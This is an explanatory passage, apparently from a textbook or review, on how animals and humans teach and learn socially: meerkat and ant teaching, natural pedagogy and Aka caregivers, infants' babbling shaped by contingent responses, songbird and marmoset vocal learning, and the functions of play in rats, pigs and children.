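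Such a rule helps only with the task it evolved for. In a later experiment, Thornton and Malapert trained adult meerkats to get food from an apparatus. The trained adults did not help the young learn the new task, and were more likely to block young observers than older ones.

A learner can get graded practice without a teacher. Black rats in Israel strip pinecones to reach the seeds, a skill that naive adult rats do not learn by themselves. Pups steal cones that their mothers have partly stripped, so they start with the easier part of the task. Adult rats can also learn if experimenters give them a series of cones with progressively fewer scales removed. As far as anyone knows, the mother does nothing special for the pups, so this is not teaching.

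### Ants, babblers and less certain cases

A *Temnothorax albipennis* ant that has found food may lead a nest-mate there by tandem running. The leader runs on only after the follower taps it with its antennae, so it takes about four times as long to reach the food as it would alone. The follower finds the food sooner than it would by searching, and its route home is more direct than the leader's first return, which suggests it has learnt the way.

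Leading a nest-mate to food is slow, and ants seem to do it because it passes on the route. The leader also gains a helper to carry the food, but recruitment alone probably doesn't explain the behaviour, because leaders sometimes pick up a nest-mate and carry it to the food, which is quicker. A carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backwards and almost certainly doesn't learn the route. When related ants move to a new nest, they lead one another at first and switch to carrying later, apparently once enough of them know the way.

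Leadbeater and colleagues object that an ant that passes on a single location is telling rather than teaching, and would reserve "teaching" for skills, concepts, rules and strategies. Hoppitt and colleagues reply that much human teaching would then count only as telling.

Pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their nestlings. The nestlings learn to associate the call with food, and after they leave the nest, adults use it to lead them to feeding places and away from danger. When Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley played extra purr calls during feeding, the nestlings learnt to respond earlier. Calling uses energy, and adults start doing it about a week before the nestlings respond, so they are unlikely to be calling just to make feeding quicker.

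Other cases meet some of the criteria but not all. In 2008, Hoppitt and colleagues rated the evidence as follows:

| Animal | Changes behaviour for the learner | Cost, or no immediate benefit | Learner learns sooner or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meerkats | strong | strong | strong |
| Pied babblers | strong | strong | strong |
| Tandem-running ants | strong | strong | moderate |
| Cheetahs | strong | strong | plausible, unproven |
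| Domestic cats | strong | plausible, unproven | strong |
| Domestic hens | strong | weak | weak |

Cheetah mothers release live prey in front of their cubs and sometimes lose it, and they release it less often when they are hungry. Nobody has shown that this makes the cubs better hunters. Laboratory experiments have shown that domestic kittens acquire hunting skills earlier if they can practise on prey their mothers bring, but researchers have not measured how much the mothers lose by bringing it.

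Some killer whales beach themselves on purpose to catch seals, and adults may teach the young to do it. The evidence is entirely observational, and the third criterion is especially hard to establish because no one could realistically withhold the adults' help from some calves and compare them with the rest.

Golden lion tamarins, a species of monkey, give a special call when they have food to offer or have found hidden prey. *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins (Leontopithecus rosalia)* describes an experiment that played these calls to juveniles, but the results don't show whether the food-offering call in particular helps them learn or whether any call would.

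Chimpanzees are missing from the 2008 list, and Hoppitt and colleagues explain their absence by the costs and benefits of teaching. Teaching is a form of help, so between relatives it should evolve if

*c* < *b* × *r*

where *c* is the cost to the teacher, *b* the benefit to the pupil and *r* how closely they are related. For half-siblings, with an *r* of one quarter, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. The benefit includes only what the pupil gains beyond what it would have learnt anyway. Young chimpanzees feed beside their mothers for years and can watch them all that time, so teaching would add little. A meerkat pup has no such chance, because an adult eats a scorpion too quickly for anyone to learn by watching. Adult meerkats also benefit directly when pups become independent, because they no longer have to feed them.

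Some chimpanzees may teach. *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* reports that after a chimpanzee gave up its termite-fishing probe to another, the donor fished and ate less, and the recipient fished and ate more. This is good evidence that the donor was worse off, but weaker evidence that the recipient became more skilled, because any chimpanzee will catch more termites once it has a tool. Practice probably does improve skill, as it does with meerkats. If mothers rarely give tools to their young, and eat less when they do, that would fit the explanation by costs and benefits quite well.

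### Natural pedagogy

People teach many things that no animal does, and Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think that infants are born ready to be taught. Their theory, natural pedagogy, begins with the problem of opaque skills. Someone who watches a toolmaker sees flakes come off a stone, but cannot see which blows matter or why. Csibra and Gergely propose that evolution equipped infants to learn such things in three steps, which Moll (2020), in *How Young Children Learn from Others*, sets out:

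1. The infant notices signals that an adult is addressing it, such as eye contact, the sing-song speech people use with babies, or its own name.
2. It expects the adult to indicate something next, for example by pointing.
3. It takes what the adult then shows or tells it as general knowledge.

If an adult catches an infant's eye and cracks a nut with a stone, the infant should conclude that nuts of this kind open when hit, not only that this one did. Csibra and Gergely think this system of teaching began about 2.5 million years ago, along with toolmaking and cooking. If they are right, all human societies should have it, no other living species should, and it should not depend on language.

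In an experiment published in 2008, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra had nine-month-olds watch an adult either address them and point at an object or silently reach for it. The infants later noticed a change in the object itself after the pointing, and a change in its position after the reaching. This fits the theory, since an object's appearance is more likely than its location to be true of others of its kind. But in 2019 Silverstein and colleagues reported two failed attempts to replicate the result.

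The signals may also work simply by getting attention. Szufnarowska and colleagues found in 2014 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze just as well after she shivered as after she made eye contact or used baby talk. Shivering attracts attention but isn't addressed to anyone. Infants could therefore learn more from adults who address them because the signals get them to look in the right place, even if they don't take what they see as general knowledge.

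Moll raises a philosophical objection. She agrees that teaching is universal and uniquely human, but thinks the theory reduces it to signals that trigger responses. In her view, children know that they need others in order to learn, and they cooperate with their teachers. She also doubts that anyone can convey a general truth without language. In one of her experiments, four-year-olds heard general facts (giraffes have black tongues) and particular ones (these giraffes are rubbing their necks). When asked to teach a pretend class, most chose the general facts, and some turned a particular fact into a general one.

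The four-year-olds clearly connected teaching with general knowledge, but they could already talk, so their results don't show what a nine-month-old assumes. The objection about language is not decisive either, because an infant that tries to open a second nut after seeing the first one cracked has generalised, whether or not anyone could have stated the rule to it. The theory's main weakness is the evidence for its third step, the step that distinguishes it from the simpler idea that infants learn more when they pay attention.

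### Teaching among the Aka

Most of the infants in these experiments came from Western countries, where adults talk to babies face to face and expect to teach them. Hewlett and Roulette looked for natural pedagogy among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, who value personal autonomy and avoid telling others, including children, what to do. They filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for an hour each, in or near their camps. Both researchers coded all the recordings, and Gergely checked that they identified natural pedagogy the same way his laboratory did.

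They counted 169 acts of teaching in about ten hours of recordings, grouped into 112 episodes. Episodes lasted 20 seconds on average, and nearly half were shorter than three seconds. Caregivers showed infants how to cut with a knife, dig for yams, build a fire and hold a baby. Eight of the ten infants experienced natural pedagogy, on average about four times an hour, and in 41 per cent of cases they imitated the adult immediately afterwards. But caregivers explained something in words only six times, and the recordings contained no baby talk.

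Aka parents catch an infant's attention and show it things, which supports the claim that adults everywhere teach this way and suggests that the habit does not depend on Western schooling. The absence of baby talk does not refute the theory, because caregivers can use other signals. But the theory becomes harder to test if almost any way of getting an infant's attention counts. Hewlett and Roulette did not test whether the infants took what they saw as general knowledge. The infants who experienced more natural pedagogy also imitated more, but this may be because adults show more to infants who like to copy.

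The overall figure depends on a broad definition. Hewlett and Roulette counted any change in a caregiver's behaviour that enhances an infant's learning, unless the learning is only a by-product, as when someone shouts "snake!" to warn the camp. But they did count moving an infant away from a fire and objecting when it hit someone, which caregivers may do mainly to prevent harm. Without these two categories, 129 acts remain, or almost 13 an hour, so the finding still holds. Hewlett and Roulette did not measure what the infants learnt, so by Caro and Hauser's third criterion, the evidence for teaching is stronger for meerkats than for the Aka. Video also can't establish what a caregiver intended.

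Many anthropologists believe that teaching is rare outside societies with schools. Margaret Mead contrasted "learning cultures", in which children take the initiative, with "teaching cultures", in which adults decide what to pass on. David Lancy reviewed anthropological and historical accounts and concluded that teaching has been largely unnecessary for most of human history. Barbara Rogoff describes Mayan children who learn by watching adults and joining in their work.

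Part of this disagreement is about what counts as teaching. Lancy means instruction by dedicated adults who adapt it to the child, and a three-second demonstration with a digging stick hardly counts. Method matters too, since an observer who follows children of all ages and records many kinds of behaviour can easily miss something so brief. But Hewlett and Roulette filmed mostly when adults were relaxing in camp, which probably raised their count. They also cite research suggesting that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children grow older. By then the teachers are often older children, and later adults other than the parents.

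Even the Aka infants were taught for less than four minutes an hour, and they practised skills for more than nine. When the Chabu, hunter-gatherers in Ethiopia, explain how children learn, they stress watching, listening and taking part more than advice. The anthropologists seem to be right that children in such societies learn mostly without instruction, though this doesn't mean that nobody teaches them.

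### What instruction can cost

Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2011 that teaching can also stop children from finding things out. They gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of tubes that could squeak, light up, play music and show a child's face in a hidden mirror. An adult told one group of children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With a second group, she did the same but broke off as if called away. With a third, she made it squeak as if by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. Each child then played with the toy alone.

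The children who received the full lesson played mostly with the squeaker, while those in the other groups explored more broadly. Children who saw the interrupted lesson had watched the same action with the same introduction, so the signals of teaching alone cannot explain the difference, which depended on whether the adult seemed to have finished.

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it does more. A knowledgeable teacher would certainly stop after the squeak if that were all, but might stop there only one time in ten if there were more to show. After a completed lesson,

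probability that the toy only squeaks = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

An adult who finds the squeak by accident, or has to leave, would stop there whether or not the toy does anything else, so the probability that it does stays at 0.5 and the child has good reason to keep looking.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing the same lesson given to an adult. They may have assumed that a teacher would show any child everything a child needs to know, but might leave out things an adult already knew.

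Narrow exploration saves time when the teacher has shown everything worth knowing, and it may prevent injuries when the tool is a machete. It is a disadvantage when the lesson leaves something out, as this one did. Older children can adjust for such omissions. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues reported in 2014 that six- and seven-year-olds explored a new toy more widely if its demonstrator had earlier left out some of another toy's functions.

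## How the reactions of others shape learning

An adult sitting beside a child with a new toy can affect what the child learns without demonstrating anything. She may praise him for finding the squeaker, frown when he bites the tube, or look up every time he makes a sound. Social supervision is the influence others have on a learner by responding to what the learner does, whether they arrange practice, correct, approve or answer. Teaching often includes social supervision, but people also supervise without meaning to teach.

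Suppose a baby babbles "ba". Its mother may answer "ball", which gives the baby an example to copy. She may say "clever girl", which is a verdict because it depends on her opinion of the sound. People who rate an AI system's answers also give verdicts. Or she may smile and move closer whenever the baby babbles, whatever the sound. This response is contingent, meaning that its timing depends on what the baby did. A prompt, delighted "ball!" combines all three, so researchers need experiments to separate their effects.

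A contingent response can teach even if it contains nothing to copy. Babies make many different sounds unprompted. If some of them bring the mother closer, and the baby likes her company, it will probably make those sounds more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. The baby can only learn this way if babbling changes its chances of getting a response:

contingency = probability of a response just after babbling − probability of a response at other times

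If a mother smiles after half of her baby's sounds and in only 5 per cent of comparable silent moments, the contingency is the difference between the two rates, 0.45. If she smiles just as often but at random, the two rates are equal and the contingency is zero.

### Babbling and well-timed smiles

In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West tested the effect of the timing of mothers' responses with 30 mothers and their eight-month-old babies. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes the procedure. Each pair first spent half an hour getting used to the playroom, then returned for a second session. For ten minutes they played as usual. For the next ten, the experimenters asked the mothers to respond without words, by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby. Half the mothers did this just after the baby made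 a sound, and the other half at times unrelated to the baby's sounds. In the last ten minutes, the experimenters no longer asked for these responses.

The babies whose mothers responded on cue babbled more, and their sounds were more like speech. The other babies' babbling did not change over the three periods, according to the broadcaster KSL.

The babies whose mothers responded at unrelated times were a yoked control group, meaning that each got the same responses as a baby in the other group, on the other baby's timetable. The two babies in each pair received the same number of smiles, but only one could bring them about. Without this control, researchers could not have ruled out that the babies babbled more just because affection cheered them up. The control babies babbled no less than before, so it is unlikely that badly timed smiles put them off and made the other group look better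 by comparison.

Sturdy and Nicoladis regard the result as a clear case of operant conditioning. Conditioning explains why the babies babbled more, but not why they babbled better, because the mothers were responding to babbling in general rather than only to the best of it. Perhaps attention brings out the most advanced sounds a baby can already make. Long, Ramsay and colleagues (2022) conclude that babies make many speech-like sounds from their own motivation, but that social interaction drives the most speech-like ones.

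Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade then tested whether babies would also learn new sound patterns. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers spoke to their nine-and-a-half-month-olds either in response to their babbling or at unrelated times. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers used full vowels and others used words that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies whose mothers responded to their babbling produced more of whichever pattern their mother used. Babies who heard the speech at unrelated times did not, even though they also had an example to copy.

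### Birds that learn from a silent audience

Goldstein and his colleagues took the idea for their 2003 experiment from songbirds. Young male brown-headed cowbirds learn to sing in the company of females, which don't sing. West and King found that a female sometimes makes a quick wing movement, called a wing stroke, after a song she prefers. When they later played songs to other females, the songs that had drawn wing strokes led to more mating displays than the songs that had not. Wing strokes are therefore good information about which songs work, but the playback test does not show that males use this information, because it measured only how females responded.

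Science News' *Babble Rousers* reported that the psychologist Michael Owren doubted that cowbirds and babies learn by the same mechanism. One important difference is that the female cowbird strokes her wing in response to only some songs, which shows the male which ones she prefers, while the mothers in the experiment responded to any babbling.

A young male zebra finch learns his song from an adult male, the tutor. Females' reactions also seem to affect how well he learns it, though researchers long thought he learned by imitation alone. In 2019, Samantha Carouso-Peck and Goldstein showed young males a video of a female fluffing up her feathers, a sign of arousal. Some saw it after they sang, and others at times unrelated to their singing. The Scientist's *Image of the Day* reports that the males that saw it after singing ended up with songs closer to their tutor's, even though the video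 did not depend on how well they had sung. The female was silent, so the video cannot have taught them what the tutor's song sounded like. Its timing must have helped them use what they had already heard, perhaps by making them practise more attentively.

Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*, raised 18 young males with an adult female and 15 alone. All could peck a key to hear the same artificial tutor song. As adults, the males raised with a female sang songs with a median similarity of 46 per cent to the tutor song, compared with 28 per cent for those raised alone. Birds that had never heard the tutor song scored about 32 per cent, so the typical male raised alone seems to have learnt little or nothing from it.

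This experiment had no yoked control, and isolation may have harmed learning. Bistere and colleagues also recorded how often females called while five other young males practised. The three males whose females called more as the males grew older copied the song well, and the other two did not. One female lived first with a good learner and then with a poor one, so differences between the females don't fully explain the result. But she may have called more to the first male because he was improving, and five birds are too few to show which caused which.

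### Do marmosets need answers from their parents?

For more than half a century, researchers thought that monkeys' calls change with age only because the animals grow. As lungs and vocal tracts get bigger, calls become longer and deeper without any learning. Researchers had good reason to hold this view, because isolation, deafness and foster parents of another species made little or no difference to the vocal development of squirrel monkeys and macaques, as *Vocal learning via social reinforcement by infant marmoset monkeys* notes.

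Marmosets, small monkeys that call a great deal and raise their young cooperatively, may be an exception. Their infants babble, mixing cries with adult calls in long strings. *The developmental dynamics of marmoset monkey vocal production* tracked these sounds and found changes that growth could not fully explain. Infants whose parents responded more also developed faster, though this might be because parents respond more to infants that already sound mature.

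Daniel Takahashi, Diana Liao and Asif Ghazanfar therefore controlled the responses themselves, using twins. They played one twin a recording of a parent's contact call one second after its cries, while the other got fewer responses, at variable delays, according to The Transmitter. Over two months, the twin with prompt responses produced adult-like contact calls earlier. Neuroscience News' *Monkey Say* reports that this twin did not call more often overall, and that neither genes nor body growth accounted for the difference. This is the best evidence that feedback speeds up vocal development in a monkey. However, the twins' responses differed in number as well as timing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing as a yoked control would.

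Gultekin and Hage (2017), in *Limiting parental feedback disrupts vocal development in marmoset monkeys*, tested whether young marmosets need feedback from their parents to develop adult calls. They compared two litters of the same parents. The twins in one litter stayed with their parents and made only adult calls by seven months. The triplets in the other litter lived apart from their parents after the third month and still babbled and cried like infants at 13 months. The triplets were heavier than the twins, so slow growth does not explain the difference.

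Yet all five marmosets produced adult calls. The triplets, who had received no direct feedback from their parents since the third month, used the adult repertoire but also kept making infant calls. Gultekin and Hage admit that early separation might have had other psychological effects, and it could well have kept young animals crying. One of the triplets had also been raised by hand.

The evidence on turn-taking is also divided. *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics* found no sign that infants with more responsive parents learnt sooner to stop calling over others. *Vocal taking turns is premature at birth* compared infants raised by their parents with hand-reared ones that had never heard an adult marmoset, and concluded that the sounds around an infant improve its turn-taking. These findings can both be right, because the hand-reared infants missed hearing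 adults as well as being answered by them. Marmosets seem to inherit the form of their calls, while parents' responses affect how soon the young produce mature calls and perhaps when they give up infant ones.

### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Young babies can distinguish speech sounds from any language, but between six and twelve months they become much worse at telling foreign ones apart. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether contact with a foreign language could prevent this decline. American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. In each, a Mandarin speaker sat about a metre away, read to them and played with toys, often making eye contact and using their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

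The researchers then tested whether the babies noticed when a repeated Mandarin consonant changed to a similar one that English lacks. They had trained the babies to turn their heads when the sound changed, rewarding them with a mechanical toy. The ten babies who completed the Mandarin sessions were right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for the eleven who had heard English. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised with Mandarin in Taiwan.

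In a second experiment, 15 babies watched the same speakers with the same books and toys on DVD, and 13 heard only the soundtrack. These babies heard 50% more Mandarin syllables than those in the live sessions, but did no better than the English group.

Hearing the sounds was not enough, but a live speaker differs from a recording in many ways. The babies paid less attention to the screen than to the live speaker (2.79 compared with 3.53 on a five-point scale). Kuhl and colleagues point out that babies who watched the video paid more attention than those who only heard the sound, yet learnt no more. That doesn't rule out attention as the cause, since both groups may have paid too little. A live speaker can also follow a baby's interest, look at the toy she is naming and respond to the baby.

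In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff used a yoked control to separate the effect of responsiveness from that of physical presence. They taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months in person, by video chat, or with a recording of someone else's video chat. The children learnt in person and by video chat but not from the recording. Two-year-olds can therefore learn words from a person on a screen if that person responds to them, though babies learning speech sounds may need something more.

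The evidence is mixed on whether taking an active part can replace a live tutor for young zebra finches. Some have learnt songs from recordings they played by pressing a key, but the isolated males in the experiment by Bistere and colleagues also controlled the recording and copied it poorly.

Babies will also treat a machine as a partner if it responds to them. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment in which babies of seven and eight months played near a remote-controlled car or an unfamiliar person. For some babies, the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when they babbled. For others, it did so on a schedule taken from another baby's session, regardless of their own babbling. After ten minutes, the car stopped responding. All the groups then became more vocal, but the babies who had played with the responsive car babbled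 the most, mainly at the car.

Goldstein, who took part in this work, suggests that babies may not need inborn knowledge of how people behave, only a "contingency detector". The experiment shows that a partner need not look human. But these babies had already spent seven months with people who responded to them, so the experiment can't show what they were born with. It also measured what they expected of the car, not whether they learnt any speech from it.

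In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) used a plush monkey that repeated each baby's sounds. Thirty babies aged five to six months vocalised more and more over three minutes of this. When the monkey fell silent, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, as if they were trying to restart it, but the pattern was not statistically significant. The study had no yoked group, in which the monkey's sounds would not have depended on the baby's, so the babies may have become noisier simply as they got used to the toy. Another 24 babies became too upset to finish.

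### Praise, scolding and a look at someone's face

Praise and scolding show a learner whether others approve of what it has done. Gruber, Bazhydai and colleagues (2021) argue in *The ABC of Social Learning* that research on social learning has neglected such emotional feedback, although a scowl or a hug is often the quickest way to convey what a group values. Animals sometimes correct their young as well. Hens, for example, scratched the ground more and pecked more at good food when they saw their chicks eating food that seemed unpalatable.

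A child who is unsure what to do can also check another person's expression before acting, which is called social referencing. James Sorce and colleagues studied it in 1985 with one-year-olds on a glass-covered table that seemed to have a shallow drop in the middle. Each baby's mother stood at the far side and held one expression. Of the 19 babies whose mothers looked happy, 14 crossed, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

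When there was no drop, few babies looked at their mothers, and those who saw a fearful face hesitated and then crossed anyway. This suggests that a fearful face did not stop babies at the drop just by upsetting them. They used their mothers' expressions mainly when they could not judge the danger for themselves. Gruber and colleagues compare a child at a busy road with a young chimpanzee that watches how a dominant animal reacts before crossing one. The chimpanzee may be using that reaction to judge the danger, or it may just be waiting to follow.

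In 1965 Albert Bandura tested whether approval influences what children learn or only what they do. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. In one version a second adult praised and rewarded the attacker, in another the second adult scolded and hit him, and in a third nothing followed. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks. Bandura then offered all the children rewards for showing what the adult had done, and the difference disappeared. The children had learnt the actions equally well, and seeing the attacker rewarded or punished had affected only their willingness to perform them.

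Approval also explains little of how children learn grammar. Parents don't consistently correct grammatical mistakes, and children often ignore the corrections they get. In some societies adults don't speak directly to children until the children can talk, yet those children still learn to speak. Sturdy and Nicoladis accept that operant conditioning may not explain everything, but want researchers to rule it out before proposing special mechanisms for language. They point to gestures such as raising the arms to be picked up, which parents reward by smiling and lifting the child. But some babies already made these gestures when the observations began at six months old, so the study could not show how the gestures started.

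Another example is the choice of language in bilingual families. In one Norwegian-English family, the child seemed to mix languages less with a parent who acted puzzled by the "wrong" one. But parents' reactions did not explain language mixing among French-English children in Montreal. These children had presumably learnt both languages mainly by hearing and using them, and their parents' reactions could at most teach them which to use with whom.

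Children learn most from others' reactions when watching people doesn't settle a question, such as whether keeping right on a path is a norm or only a habit. A child can find out by walking on the left and being scolded, or by seeing another child scolded for it.

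## What play teaches

Playmates react to one another too. If a young rat plays too roughly, its partner may fight back or avoid it afterwards. But play takes time and energy, and an animal absorbed in it may miss an approaching predator. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) reasons that play must bring benefits that outweigh these drawbacks, or it would not have persisted in so many species. Most of the benefits researchers have proposed are forms of learning, and they have been hard to demonstrate.

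### What counts as play

In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), the psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed that behaviour is play only if it meets five criteria:

1. It does not fully serve its usual purpose in the form or situation in which it occurs.
2. The animal does it spontaneously, voluntarily, for pleasure or for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated or aimed at a different target.
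4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed form.
5. The animal does it when it is fed, healthy and not under stress.

Wrestling rats meet these criteria easily. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* that a playing rat tries to nuzzle the nape of its partner's neck, while a rat in a serious fight bites the flanks and rump. The player on top also often gives up its advantage, so the two take turns attacking.

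Piglets are a borderline case of play. They push, knock heads and bite in play much as they do in real fights, and the stronger piglet doesn't hold back, unlike the stronger player in many other species. Some researchers think playing and fighting form a single continuum in pigs. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020) still count piglets' mock fights as play. They point out that these bouts, unlike real fights, do not escalate step by step, and that they can occur alongside head tossing and pivoting.

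The other criteria support this view. Beaten piglets often start another bout, which suggests that they take part willingly. Mock fights also seem to do little of what real fights do. Piglets have already settled their order at the sow's teats before they begin to play, and those that play-fought more did not have more scratches the next day. The piglets were warm, well fed and free to stop. They were probably playing, but someone watching a video can't always tell play from a real quarrel, and counting quarrels as play would make it harder to find out what play does.

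### Four ideas about what the young gain

Play may be practice for adult skills. Kittens pounce on leaves and later on mice. If the pouncing is practice, kittens that do more of it should become better hunters than kittens that do less or cannot play at all.

A play fight also lets each animal find out how strong it and its partner are, at less risk than in a real fight. This should help the animal decide when to give up, even if it doesn't become a better fighter. Animals that usually win in play should also tend to become dominant later.

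Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play is training for the unexpected. Playing animals often put themselves at a disadvantage, for example by rolling onto their backs or leaping so wildly that they lose their balance. This may teach them to recover from a fall or a fright when mistakes do little harm. If so, playful animals should cope better with surprises of many kinds, even if they fight and hunt no better than others.

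Finally, play could pass on local skills. Children who play at digging yams are copying something they have seen adults do, and an older playmate can show them how to hold the stick. If so, the young should play at different things in communities where adults do different things, and researchers should be able to trace particular skills to playmates.

### Rats that could not play

Researchers have usually stopped young rats from playing by housing them alone. Isolation also deprives them of grooming, warmth and all other social contact, and it is stressful in itself. So if the rats grow up abnormal, the lack of play may have little to do with it.

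Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, tried to stop young rats from playing without isolating them. They divided the cages of some pairs with a clear plastic sheet with small holes. The two rats could see, hear, smell and to some extent touch each other, but they couldn't wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and control pairs shared an undivided cage. One experiment lasted from day 26 to day 40 of the rats' lives, which includes the age when rats play most, and another from day 21 to day 45. Afterwards all the rats lived in normal company.

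Months after the longer experiment, the researchers put a smaller, unfamiliar male into each adult male's cage. Males that had spent their youth alone were clearly more aggressive towards the intruder than the controls were. Males from divided cages fell in between, and their difference from the controls narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Marquardt and colleagues conclude that lack of play increased aggression. That may well be right, since groups of ten males are small enough to miss a real effect, but the clear result came from males that had lacked company as well as play.

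The mating results are better evidence about play itself, because males from divided cages did about as badly as isolated ones. After the shorter experiment, both groups mounted females at a lower rate than the controls did. After the longer one, about 40 per cent of the deprived males failed to ejaculate in either of two tests, compared with 12.5 per cent of the controls. But that was only one control male out of eight, and the researchers compared each group's failure rate with the 10 per cent expected from earlier research rather than with the controls' rate.

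Lack of play alone does not easily explain one result. After the shorter experiment, males from divided cages spent unusually long near other rats, but isolated males did not, and neither did males from the longer experiment. Marquardt and colleagues suggest that missing play at different ages has opposite effects, which could cancel each other out. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

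Females showed none of these effects as adults. In a separate test, young rats of both sexes that were still living behind dividers took longer than controls to free a trapped cagemate during the first six days of testing, but they caught up in the next six. This test had only four or five rats per group.

Marquardt and colleagues regard the extra aggression as evidence against play as practice, because rats that had missed their practice should have fought less. That doesn't quite follow, since a rat can be ready to attack without being skilled at fighting, and nobody tested how these males would do against an equal opponent. They propose that play teaches a rat to read its partner's signals and adjust to them. A male without this experience may not know how to keep a confrontation from escalating. On this account, the rat would be learning how to deal with partners in general rather than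 how strong each one is.

The divider did not fully isolate the effect of play either, because rats behind it couldn't groom each other normally and had only half a cage each. Another method is to give a young rat a companion that seldom plays, such as an adult. Heather Bell, Sergio Pellis and Bryan Kolb did this in 2010 to study two regions at the front of the brain. Play with other juveniles changed the branching of nerve cells in the medial prefrontal cortex. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the number of companions mattered more than whether they played.

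According to Pellis and colleagues, rats don't need these regions to play, but they need the prefrontal cortex to adjust their play to a partner's identity and actions. Play may therefore develop the part of the brain that later helps a rat get along with others. This could plausibly explain the behaviour of deprived males, but the changes in nerve cells and in behaviour could also be separate effects of the same experience.

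Play fighting gives rats both exercise and social contact. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, Liu, Ilčíková and colleagues (2023) separately reduced each in an experiment with 53 male rats. The rats were housed with wire mesh between them and a neighbour, and had an hour of play each weekday. Some played under a ceiling three to four and a half centimetres high, where they could touch and crawl but never pin each other down. Others played in a normal cage with a rat from a less playful strain, so they played less and their play was more one-sided.

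Liu and colleagues then tickled the rats to imitate a play fight and recorded their ultrasonic calls. Neither restriction changed how often the rats made the high calls that accompany pleasure or the lower calls of distress. Dislike of rough contact therefore seems unlikely to be why rats deprived of play become aggressive, although the researchers did not test aggression.

### Play fights and real fights

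Lynda Sharpe studied wild meerkats in the Kalahari and reported in 2005 that those that had play-fought more when young were no more successful in later fights. This is evidence against the idea that play fighting is practice for real fights. In related work, she found no sign that play made meerkats less aggressive or affected which of them left the group together. All her meerkats had played, so she could show that extra play brought no advantage, but not whether meerkats need some play.

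Weller and colleagues counted the play fights of piglets before weaning, then let pairs of pigs that didn't know each other fight at eight weeks of age. They compared 19 pairs in which both pigs had played more than usual with 19 in which both had played less. The more playful pigs had averaged 41 observed play fights, and the others 13. The amount of play made no difference to how long the contests lasted, how many scratches the pigs received or how much the effort changed their blood sugar.

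But the playful pigs may have known their own strength better. The heavier pig tended to win when both had played a lot, while weight didn't affect the outcome when both had played little. To find out how pigs decide when to give up, Weller and colleagues examined how the cost of a contest depended on each pig's weight. There are two main possibilities:

- If a pig fights until it reaches its own limit, a heavier loser should make the contest costlier because it can hold out longer. A heavier winner should make it slightly costlier too.
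- If a pig compares itself with its opponent, a heavier loser should again make the contest costlier, but a heavier winner should make it cheaper, because the loser sees sooner that it has no chance.

The playful pairs fitted the first pattern, and the pairs that had played little fitted neither. The researchers had expected playful pairs to fit the second, because they thought play would teach pigs to judge their opponents. Play may instead have given the pigs a sense of their own limits. But the researchers did not randomly assign piglets to play more or less, so the playful ones might also have been dominant piglets that got more milk.

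Turner and colleagues used piglets from the same project to test whether patterns of who played with whom were linked to any benefits. Piglets that more partners had invited to play received fewer scratches in the staged contest. None of the other measures clearly predicted injuries in that contest or after the researchers mixed the pigs into new groups. When researchers test this many relationships, one may well look significant by chance.

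Yellow-bellied marmots that won in play tended to rank higher later in life. Play may have taught them who was stronger, but the same pattern would appear if they had learnt nothing, because strong animals would win both in play and in later contests.

The evidence from hunting also gives the practice theory little support. Tim Caro studied domestic cats around 1980 and found that how much kittens played did not reliably predict how well they hunted as adults. Kittens raised with toys were not clearly better at catching prey than those raised without them. Experience with live prey helped more. A cat that never had a toy can still learn by hunting, so play may be useful to kittens without being necessary.

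The theory that play trains animals for the unexpected is hard to test, because almost any difficulty can count as unexpected. Pigs don't fit the theory well, since they don't put themselves at a disadvantage when they play fight. Robert and Johanna Fagen reported in 2004 that brown bear cubs in Alaska were more likely to survive if they played more. This is consistent with the theory, but also with play having several other general benefits. Vigorous cubs may also simply play more and be more likely to survive.

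### Playgroups in foraging societies

None of these animal studies tests whether play passes on local skills. Children in hunter-gatherer societies offer a better test, because they often spend much of the day in mixed-age groups and some of the skills they need take decades to master. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, reviewed 58 publications on 34 such societies. The table shows the general pattern they found.

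| Stage | What children learn | Mainly from or with |
|---|---|---|
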